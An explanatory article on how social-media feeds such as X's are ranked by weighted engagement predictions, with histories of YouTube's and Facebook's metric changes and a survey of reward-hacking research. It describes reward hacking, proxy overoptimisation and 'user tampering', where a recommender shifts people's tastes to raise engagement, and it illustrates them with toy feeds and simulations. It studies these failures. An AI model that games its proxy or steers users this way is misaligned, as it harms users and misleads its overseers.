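# How social-media ranking systems game engagement and polarisation measures

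## How a social-media feed is ranked and what it is ranked for

A social-media feed is the list of posts, pictures or videos that a person scrolls through on a service such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter). Many feeds once showed the newest items first. Most large platforms now use a recommender system, which is software that picks a small number of items for each user from a very large pool and puts them in order. It scores every item under consideration and places the highest-scoring ones at the top. Most of the pool never appears in the user's feed.

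The score rests mainly on predictions of what the user will do, such as click, like, reply, share or keep watching. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) call these actions engagement, and they count time spent on an item as engagement too. Platforms use engagement as a proxy for what people get out of a feed, or for the feed's effect on society, because engagement is much easier to measure. A ranker can then raise its score without delivering the benefit, a failure that machine-learning researchers call reward hacking. The same problem could arise if a platform replaced engagement with a measure of how polarised its users are and had the ranker lower it.

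### From the pool to the feed

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, divide a typical recommender into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation makes a quick selection, using little computation, from what may be billions of remaining items. Ranking scores each candidate for the individual user, and re-ranking adjusts the order for other reasons, for instance to avoid ten similar posts in a row.

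X's ranking system is the easiest to examine in detail because the company has published much of its code. Suppose a local reporter posts about a new bus lane, and Ana, who does not follow the reporter, opens the app an hour later.

X (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts that the user follows, so the bus-lane post can reach Ana only through the other source, Phoenix, which searches posts from the whole platform. Phoenix turns Ana's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X released in 2025 and put the resulting pool at about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the feed.

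Filters then remove duplicates, posts that Ana has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted. They also drop posts more than 48 hours old, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the code X released in August 2026.

Next, a neural network estimates how likely Ana is to take each of the fifteen actions listed in X's description. Most are positive, such as liking the post, replying to it, clicking on it, lingering on it or following its author, but they also include pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The network evaluates each candidate post separately, so a post's probabilities do not depend on which other posts are in the pool.

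The value function, a formula, then turns the probabilities into a single score:

$$S = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_K p_K$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the probabilities as forecasts, which can be right or wrong, and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each action is worth.

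Say the bus-lane post competes with a holiday photo from Ana's cousin, whom she follows. All the numbers below are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Bus lane: probability | Bus lane: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Click | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Report | −200 | 0.0001 | −0.02 | 0.0005 | −0.10 |
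| **Score** | | | **0.20** | | **0.29** |

The bus-lane post ranks above the photo because of its predicted replies, although Ana is less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. If the weight on a reply is cut from 10 to 4, the photo leads by 0.14 to 0.11, even though nothing about Ana or either post has changed. Real weights have changed by about as much. Li and Gao record that a reply counted 13.5 in X's 2023 code and 5.0 in the weights of August 2026.

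Because the ranking formula is a weighted sum, a high predicted chance of one action can make up for a low chance of another at a fixed rate, a property called engagement fungibility. Antipov gives X's August weights as 0.5 for a like, 0.4 for a click, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it, so a given chance of a reply adds ten times as much to the score as the same chance of a like. The basic sum has no term for the mood of the reply, so a furious reply and a grateful one that are equally likely add the same amount.

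The weights multiply the probabilities that one particular viewer will take each action, not running totals of those actions. X explained this in a note added to the code the next day, after some readers concluded from the −234 weight on a report that one report cancels 468 likes. X also said there that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On an average post, the risk of a report therefore subtracts less than half of what the expected likes add.

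After adding up a post's score, X adjusts it. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow, which lowers the bus-lane post from 0.29 to about 0.22, just ahead of the photo. It multiplies the scores of further posts by the same author by progressively smaller numbers, and a separate step spaces out similar posts. Little-seen posts by small accounts can be moved up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. After a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence, the system mixes in advertisements, and Ana sees the bus-lane post one place above her cousin's photo.

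### Four things a platform can maximise

Critics often charge that platforms "maximise engagement". Cunningham and colleagues, who include staff of LinkedIn and Pinterest, point out that a statement of this kind can refer to four different levels of decision:

1. The topline objective is a goal for the whole company or for a team, such as revenue or the number of daily active users.
2. The holdback objective is a team's goal over six to twelve months. The company compares users who received the team's new features with a held-back group who did not.
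3. The launch objective decides whether a single feature goes live, usually after a test of one or two weeks. Typical measures are changes in clicks and in impressions (showings of an item to a user).
4. The value-function objective is a term in the ranking formula itself, for example the predicted probability of a click.

The number of daily active users is a measure of retention, or how much people keep coming back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. The ranking formula still relies on clicks and likes because the app records a click within seconds, whereas nobody can observe how much one post did to bring a user back next month. Ranking for clicks can also improve retention, since in experiments people with engagement-ranked feeds come back more than people with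 chronological feeds.

The connection is loose, though. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for working out which weights would maximise retention. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations. Records of past behaviour are more plentiful, but it is hard to separate the effect of the posts from differences between the people who saw them. Many teams work to short-term engagement targets, mainly because these are easier to measure, according to Cunningham. A change can therefore pass a two-week launch test and still lose users over a year. The reverse happened at YouTube in 2012, when it began targeting watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, and retention later rose.

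Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, deny in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that Instagram ranks posts to keep people on the app for as long as possible. They describe the goal as value to the user. Moehring and colleagues count Instagram among the platforms that optimise for predicted engagement. Both accounts can be right, because the first concerns the company's aim and the second concerns the terms in its ranking formula. Even a sincere account of the aim is therefore weak evidence about what the formula rewards.

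### What the platforms now disclose

X has published the most about how it ranks its feed. In January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, promised to open-source the code of a new system and update it every month, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Larger updates followed in May and August, and the August update included the working weights. X says it eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules, leaving a neural network to learn from users' behaviour. Some rules remain, such as the multipliers applied after scoring, and people still choose the weights.

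The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release, found in early December 2026 that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and that for a click was 0.274. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Mick also describes new labels for posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. According to X's comments in the code, predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post labelled for reply-baiting. One switch is missing from the public code, so outsiders cannot tell whether this rule is in force. If it is, X has conceded that users could game its reply count.

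X's system uses language models in two ways. The ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. It takes in a record of a user's actions and outputs probabilities. Bekavac and Mayer also found that the 2025 code uses Grok for moderation and annotation, where it gives posts labels that later stages use. Their audit found 13 places where that code relied on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The August 2026 release is fuller, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Reading the code also reveals less than it used to. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, noted that earlier versions openly contained measurements relating to Musk's own posts and to the two American parties,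 whereas a learned model now controls the selection.

X may next give more weight to the time users spend on posts. In October 2026, Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Mick found that the formula already had a term for finishing a video, with a weight of zero.

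Meta, TikTok and YouTube describe their ranking systems in words, and these descriptions are much harder to check. According to Meta's account, as summarised by Moehring and colleagues in March 2025, Facebook and Instagram predict how likely users are to tap, watch or otherwise respond, with different predictions for different formats. On Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said the company was working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer).

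Moehring and colleagues give retention and time spent as TikTok's two key metrics, with predictions of likes, comments and watching as lower-level objectives. Their source is a journalist's report, not a document TikTok published. YouTube's fullest account of its ranking is from 2021. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company asks a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, trains a model to predict how everyone else would have rated them, and uses these predictions in ranking along with viewers' behaviour.

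### Divided audiences and isolated ones

Polarisation has two meanings that matter for feeds. Ideological polarisation is the distance between people's opinions on issues, such as how high taxes should be. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political group relative to one's own. One can be high while the other is low. For example, neighbours who want the same tax rate may still detest each other's party.

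Researchers often measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. If the gap later shrinks to 45, the person may have warmed to the other party by ten points or cooled towards their own, so both ratings should be checked to see which one changed.

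Two communities are isolated when they seldom see or interact with each other's posts, regardless of how they feel about each other. Chess players and anglers may never meet online, yet bear each other no ill will. Supporters of rival parties are divided but not isolated if they spend whole evenings replying to each other and end up angrier. When a ranking formula rewards replies, the system can score higher by prolonging these arguments.

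X may have provided an example. In July 2026 it fixed a fault that could have been filling feeds with posts from accounts users did not follow, and MediaPost's *X* (2026) named this as a possible factor in the app's volatility. Hostility can also arise without contact. In a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter that Cunningham and colleagues cite, posts about the opposing political group got about twice as many shares as posts about people's own group, and partisans can share such complaints among themselves without ever meeting the people they complain about. A more mixed feed does not reliably soften people's attitudes either. In an experiment that Li and Gao mention, researchers reduced the share of like-minded sources in people's Facebook feeds, and users' attitudes did not measurably change.

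## When optimising a proxy becomes reward hacking

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. Goodhart was discussing monetary policy, but his observation, now called Goodhart's law, applies to any proxy objective that somebody starts to optimise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, explains that optimisation amplifies slight differences between the stated goal and the real one. Clicks may track what people get out of posts quite well until a platform starts using clicks to choose which posts to show. Researchers disagree about when the resulting gap amounts to reward hacking, so the same feed can qualify under one definition but not another.

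### A feed with three kinds of post

In this hypothetical example, which uses invented numbers, a platform has three kinds of posts. One kind, bait, has headlines that promise more than the post delivers, so people click and regret it.

| Kind of post | Share of supply | Click rate | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 40% | 0.10 | +2 |
| Dull | 50% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Bait | 10% | 0.15 | −1 |

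A time-ordered feed shows the three kinds in proportion to their supply, so the average post is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. Click rate and value correlate at about 0.38, mainly because the many dull posts are low on both. An analyst who surveyed users about posts from this feed could reasonably conclude that clicks are a rough guide to value.

Now the platform ranks posts by click rate and shows only the top of the list. Bait comes first, then useful posts, then dull ones.

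| Share of supply shown | Average click rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.065 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.110 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 0.117 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 10% or less | 0.150 | −1.00 |

Mild ranking that drops the bottom half of the list removes every dull post and doubles the average value. Any further cut removes only useful posts, so clicks keep rising while value falls. Once the feed shows less than about 23% of the available posts, users would be better off with no ranking. Real feeds are much more selective than that. If a tenth of the roughly 1,700 posts in X's pool were bait and X ranked by clicks alone, a user would scroll past 170 bait posts before reaching a useful one.

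### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy can expect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

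$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. Clicks are also hackable in the three-post feed, since moving from useful posts to bait raises clicks and lowers value.

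Clicks could fail as a proxy even if they ranked every kind of post correctly. If pleasant posts with a click rate of 0.08 and a value of 0.5 replace the bait, useful posts rank first on both clicks and value, pleasant ones second and dull ones last. But switching from a feed of half useful and half dull posts to one of only pleasant posts raises the average click rate from 0.06 to 0.08 and lowers the average value from 1 to 0.5. Every such switch is ruled out only if the pleasant posts' click rate is exactly 0.04, a quarter of the way from dull to useful, because their value is also a quarter of the way.

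The general result rests on the same arithmetic, because a stochastic policy can mix actions in any proportions and its expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either be constant, and so useless, or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. This still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only those that hardly ever act at random. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. If the platform could choose only between all-useful, all-pleasant and all-dull feeds, clicks would be an unhackable proxy. Real feeds are mixtures, so the stricter result applies to them.

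The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but it gives little indication of how often things go wrong and leaves open whether any training process would move from one policy to the other. It also counts harmless pairs. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a robot learning to wash dishes would not find that policy. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a proxy is hackable does not reveal whether the policy it produces is good or bad. Nearly every engagement formula is hackable in this sense, so hackability cannot be used to tell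 a decent formula from a terrible one.

### Worse than the reference feed

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that definition too restrictive and start from how people choose proxies. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a quantity that goes with success under those conditions. Their definition therefore has two parts. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward under a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

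$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys because, under normal driving, higher speeds mean shorter journeys. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but everyone behind the blocking cars waited indefinitely. The true reward, based on total commuting time, was about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

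A time-ordered feed can serve as the base policy, or reference feed. Clicks correlate with value in that feed, so they qualify as a proxy. The all-bait feed has a value of −1, below the reference feed's 0.7, so it is a clear case of reward hacking. The feed that shows the top half of posts has a value of 1.4, so it is not reward hacking, even though a fifth of its posts are bait.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking differently. It deals with systems that generate several candidate answers and pick the one with the highest score, which is close to what a ranker does. Under its definition, hacking starts when stricter selection keeps raising the proxy while the true reward falls. The feed that shows the top 30% of posts meets this definition, because its value has dropped to 1 from the 1.4 it reached with weaker selection. It does not meet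 Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which compares it with a feed that has no ranking, because 1 is still more than 0.7.

Whether a feed counts as reward hacking also depends on the choice of reference feed. Suppose the time-ordered feed holds only posts from accounts the user follows, and 60% of these are useful and 40% dull. The reference value is then 1.2, and the same top-30% feed now counts as hacking.

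Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm optimisation can do:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is a gain over the base policy, each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under that policy, and $r$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy differs from the base policy. For a feed, each post has a ratio, which is its type's share of the new feed divided by that type's share of the reference feed, and $\chi^2$ is the average of this ratio over the posts in the new feed, minus one.

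In the top-half feed, useful posts and bait both double their share, so $\chi^2$ is 1. The formula guarantees a gain in value of at least 0.08 (the actual gain is 0.7). In the all-bait feed, bait has ten times its former share, so $\chi^2$ is 9. The formula allows a loss of up to 2.9 (the actual loss is 1.7). A platform with a good estimate of the correlation could therefore show that mild ranking is safe without knowing the value of every post. Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training penalty for straying from the base policy. In all five of their test environments, optimising the proxy did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with a well-tuned version of their penalty.

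### Four routes to failure

A high score can fail to reflect real value for several reasons, which call for different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms. In a feed, these correspond to selecting on noise, leaving the range where the score correlated with value, changing the user, and publishers gaming the score.

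A ranker's click predictions contain errors, so the posts at the top are there partly on merit and partly because their predicted clicks were too high. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew, choosing the highest-scoring one increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Choosing randomly among the high-scoring actions, with higher scores more likely to be picked, helped modestly.

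*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that how much noise matters depends on how extreme the errors get. The paper models the score as the true value plus an independent error. If both follow a normal distribution, the score stays useful even under very strict selection. If true value has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, so that a few are enormous, the average true value of the selected items rises at first as selection gets stricter, then sinks back towards what it would have been with no selection. For errors like these, the paper suggests that a correlation of 0.99 between score and true value does not justify keeping less than the top 14% of items, and that keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

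Independent noise can erase the benefit of ranking, but it can't make a feed worse than the unranked average, because a better post always has at least as good a chance of clearing a given score. A feed does worse than that only if the errors favour bad posts, as they do with bait. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the size of the extreme errors depends on true value, the loss from optimising can grow without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of value.

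The three-post feed fails even though its click rates are exact and contain no noise. More clicks mean more value up to a click rate of 0.10, but less value beyond it. Among the top half of posts, the correlation between clicks and value is −1. *Embedded Agency* likens this kind of failure to extrapolating a trend beyond the data, and considers it harder to anticipate than noise because the change can be sudden. The platform in the example could have anticipated the reversal by surveying users separately about its most-clicked posts, but not from the overall correlation of 0.38.

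A ranker can also change the people whose clicks it counts. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with building so many windmills that they slow the wind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the recommender has already shown. They scored 100,000 versions of the recommender on a test that underestimated the drift. Test scores and the user's actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8, yet the version with the best test score delivered a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this toy model as strong evidence about real platforms, but it shows how a test on a fixed set of users can miss the recommender's effect on them. Some researchers call it user tampering when a recommender shifts people's opinions as part of a strategy for long-term engagement.

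Finally, publishers respond to the score, so if bait earns views, they will make more of it. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a similar story, possibly a legend, in which British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Suppose bait grows from 10% to 30% of all posts, while useful posts fall to 30% and dull ones to 40%. The average value of the time-ordered feed then drops from 0.7 to 0.3. An experiment comparing the ranked feed with this time-ordered feed would miss that loss, because the ranking has already lowered the value of the feed used as the baseline.

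Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, describes a new recommender in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The recommender improved several business metrics, but without extra filtering it also gave significantly more exposure to "viral content farms", which mostly repackage clips from other videos. The engineers then cut the reward for such videos whenever their share of the feed exceeded a set level.

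*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the four-way scheme's "adversarial" category covers too much and that plain noise is not what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some merit for feeds, because noise alone makes ranking disappointing but not harmful. The categories also overlap. Bait, for example, falls outside the range where clicks track value, often because a publisher worked out what gets clicks.

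### Whether a ranker can hack anything

X's ranker predicts users' actions and adds up the weighted predictions. Like other typical rankers, it has no plan and no desire for a high score, so the word "hacking" wrongly suggests cunning.

The formal definitions require neither intent nor planning. Skalse and colleagues count any search that tends towards higher-scoring policies as optimisation, and Laidlaw and colleagues compare only results. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends, and widens under optimisation pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supports this with experiments in which true reward diverged from a learned proxy, using language models that its authors thought too weak to manipulate the proxy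 on purpose. Planning matters most for changing users, because a system that plans ahead could steer people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, whereas a short-sighted one would do so only by accident.

A narrower but stronger objection draws on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post that separates two meanings of the term. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that scores well on a flawed reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given to it in words. A conventional ranker receives no such task, so only misspecified-reward exploitation could apply. But the post ties that to reinforcement learning, and warns that reading a hidden reward into every kind of training makes the idea too broad. A click predictor is trained to forecast clicks and is not rewarded for causing them, and in the three-post example it makes no errors.

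The whole system is a better candidate for reward hacking than the predictor. People write a platform's value function as an explicit score, and the ranker picks whatever scores highest. The platform then records users' reactions and retrains on them, which is why *Recommendations are a game*, an essay from the newsletter *Interconnects*, describes recommendation as slow reinforcement learning in batches. Some newer recommenders are clearer cases because their developers train them directly with reinforcement learning. Kuaishou's engineers wrote in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) that their feed's learned reward model was "susceptible to reward hacking". They turned to feedback from real users, which they believe directly reflects users' preferences. That protects against errors in the reward model, but the feedback includes watch time, so engagement can still differ from value.

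*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) distinguishes reward hacking, which usually refers to an algorithm's internal behaviour, from the failures of metrics in the wider world, which mix human and algorithmic behaviour. On a social platform, staff choose the weights, publishers write posts to attract clicks, and users click on them. The term "reward hacking" still describes the result accurately, but it can make a company's decision look like a software fault, for example when managers know that a weight on replies fills feeds with quarrels and keep it anyway.

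### Whose reward counts

Every definition above relies on a true reward, and nobody has written one down for social media. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes between what a designer wants (the ideal specification), the formula the designer builds in (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). Rudner and Toner presume that the ideal for social media is to maximise engagement without radicalising some of the users. That is a company's ideal, but a user might want to spend less time on the app, and other people care how the feed affects voters. A bait-filled feed that keeps people clicking and radicalises nobody would meet the company's ideal but not that user's.

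So it makes little sense to call a feed hacked without saying whose goal it fails. Laidlaw and colleagues' test, however, requires only a judgement of which of two feeds is better, not a full account of what is valuable. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, treat the true reward as unobservable. Their method collects preferences between the behaviour of a proxy-optimised policy and that of a reference policy, and uses them to correct the proxy. It worked well in simulations, but a statistical model supplied the preferences, and real users are likely to be less consistent.

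In the three-post example, the all-bait feed is worse than the time-ordered one as long as a bait post is worth less than about 0.89 to the user, so people can reach that verdict without agreeing on a value of exactly −1. Another option is to train a policy against a whole set of plausible rewards instead of trusting one, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does.

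Users' preferences still leave out harm to other people. Someone may prefer a feed that makes them despise their neighbours. Researchers need a separate measure, such as a feeling thermometer, to detect that harm. If a platform then ranks posts to improve thermometer scores, those scores become another proxy.

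## What platforms' own records show about ranking by engagement

Platforms have several times changed the measure they ranked by after finding that it no longer tracked what they wanted. The best-documented cases are YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012, Facebook's adoption of "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, and Facebook's decision in 2021 to stop boosting political posts that people seemed likely to comment on or share. The evidence comes from company announcements, internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, and an off-the-record workshop of industry staff.

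### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube chose its related and recommended videos by the number of clicks they received, according to YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012). Some uploaders had learned to attract clicks to videos that offered little to watch. The so-called Reply Girls copied the tags of popular videos so that their own videos would appear beside them, and relied on cleavage to attract clicks. In a 2012 interview with WNYC Studios, Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering director, described thumbnails that showed a boxing knockout when the video contained only someone talking about the fight. A viewer looking for the real footage might click on several such videos, and each click counted in that video's favour.

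When YouTube began recommending videos by time watched, it told creators that it favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. According to YouTube's 2021 account of the system, views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time rose just as quickly, and Business Insider later reported that it was growing by 50% a year. That growth is weak evidence that viewers were better off, because YouTube was now ranking by watch time. Retention also rose later, which is better evidence because YouTube was not ranking by it directly.

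Creators soon tried to guess the new formula. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish more of them, and others made them longer to gain more watch time. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire. But in Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022), a former employee of YouTube, Facebook and Twitter recalls that ranking by watch time led to needlessly long videos. Surge AI was promoting human ratings as an alternative, so it had a reason to emphasise this failure.

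In 2015 YouTube began demoting sensationalist, tabloid-style videos, and it later introduced "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that the company was also using an internal measure of quality to guide search results, advertising and creators' pay before it had decided how to define quality.

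Ratings also have a weakness, because a channel's viewers are mostly its fans. Bergen and Shaw describe a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose recent videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. YouTube has acknowledged that people can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it employs people to judge whether videos are authoritative or "borderline", meaning close to breaking its rules, and trains software to copy their judgments. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Watch time still matters to the company, and a Google executive highlighted growth in watch time to investors in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *YouTube creators report drops in Shorts viewership after September algorithm change*.

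### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less, and a long decline in original posts continued. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the ranking system would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less public motive in the leaked documents: staff feared users might eventually leave.

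Facebook's staff chose the weights in just over a month, according to a CNN report by Metz, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, to predict how much this feedback would increase posting. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each action kept people posting, which benefits Facebook even when users don't find the interaction meaningful.

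A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a comment of at least five tokens (roughly, words) earned 30. Facebook could multiply these points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. At the 0.3 rate, a five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. Many people in the survey had cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare without text counted five times as much as a like. All of these actions are forms of engagement, so Facebook had reweighted its old proxy more than it had replaced it.

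The new measure did help the company at first. In tests in August 2018 it slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. The leaked documents show mixed results for time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 research note in which time spent looking at the News Feed rose. The change was reducing daily use on Android phones in India by April 2018, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it no longer increased the number of visits.

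It is much less clear that users benefited. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison with a group that didn't get the change, in which the change raised the share of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Another internal survey, of 100,000 people, found no difference in general well-being, which was the public reason for the change.

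Publishers complained that the points rewarded quarrels. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that a post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. In Poland, one party's social-media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Both had reason to blame the algorithm, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the party had its own attacks to justify. Nieman Lab reported a 2019 analysis in which divisive topics and angry reactions dominated Facebook news, but cautioned that such material might have risen anyway.

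Facebook's own analysis gives the complaints some support. In November 2018 a researcher there found that links to BuzzFeed stories drew more clicks when the comments were more negative, and found the same pattern for other publishers among 13 examined. This is only a correlation, since an upsetting story could attract both clicks and angry comments. The leaked memos are good evidence of what staff measured and worried about, because staff wrote them for colleagues and not for the public. They are weaker evidence of how typical each result was, because the leak covers only part of the company's records and reporters quoted only part of the leak.

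The documents also show that the measure was hard to change once teams had adopted it. One part of the formula, called downstream MSI, boosted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. In spring 2020, after tests in which reducing it limited false content, Facebook removed it for posts about health, politics and public affairs. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed going further. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg would not launch the wider change if it meant a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had introduced to improve people's lives.

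In an undated proposal, Facebook staff suggested removing downstream MSI for all posts, partly because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in high-risk countries. Staff had already lowered the weight of an angry reaction to 1.5 and planned to cut it to zero in late 2020. Before settling on zero, they discussed with the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

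### Removing comments and shares from civic ranking

In February 2021, Stepanov and Gupta announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that Facebook would test showing people less politics, which they said users had asked for. That August, Facebook said it was putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and more on how likely users were to respond negatively. The change was larger than this suggested. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document in which staff wrote that they "take away all weight" for those two predictions. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta, applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

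Meta reported that people in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable. But a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, quoted by Social Media Today, found that publishers Facebook rated as high quality lost more views than outlets users considered less trustworthy, that complaints about misinformation rose, and that charitable donations through Facebook fell.

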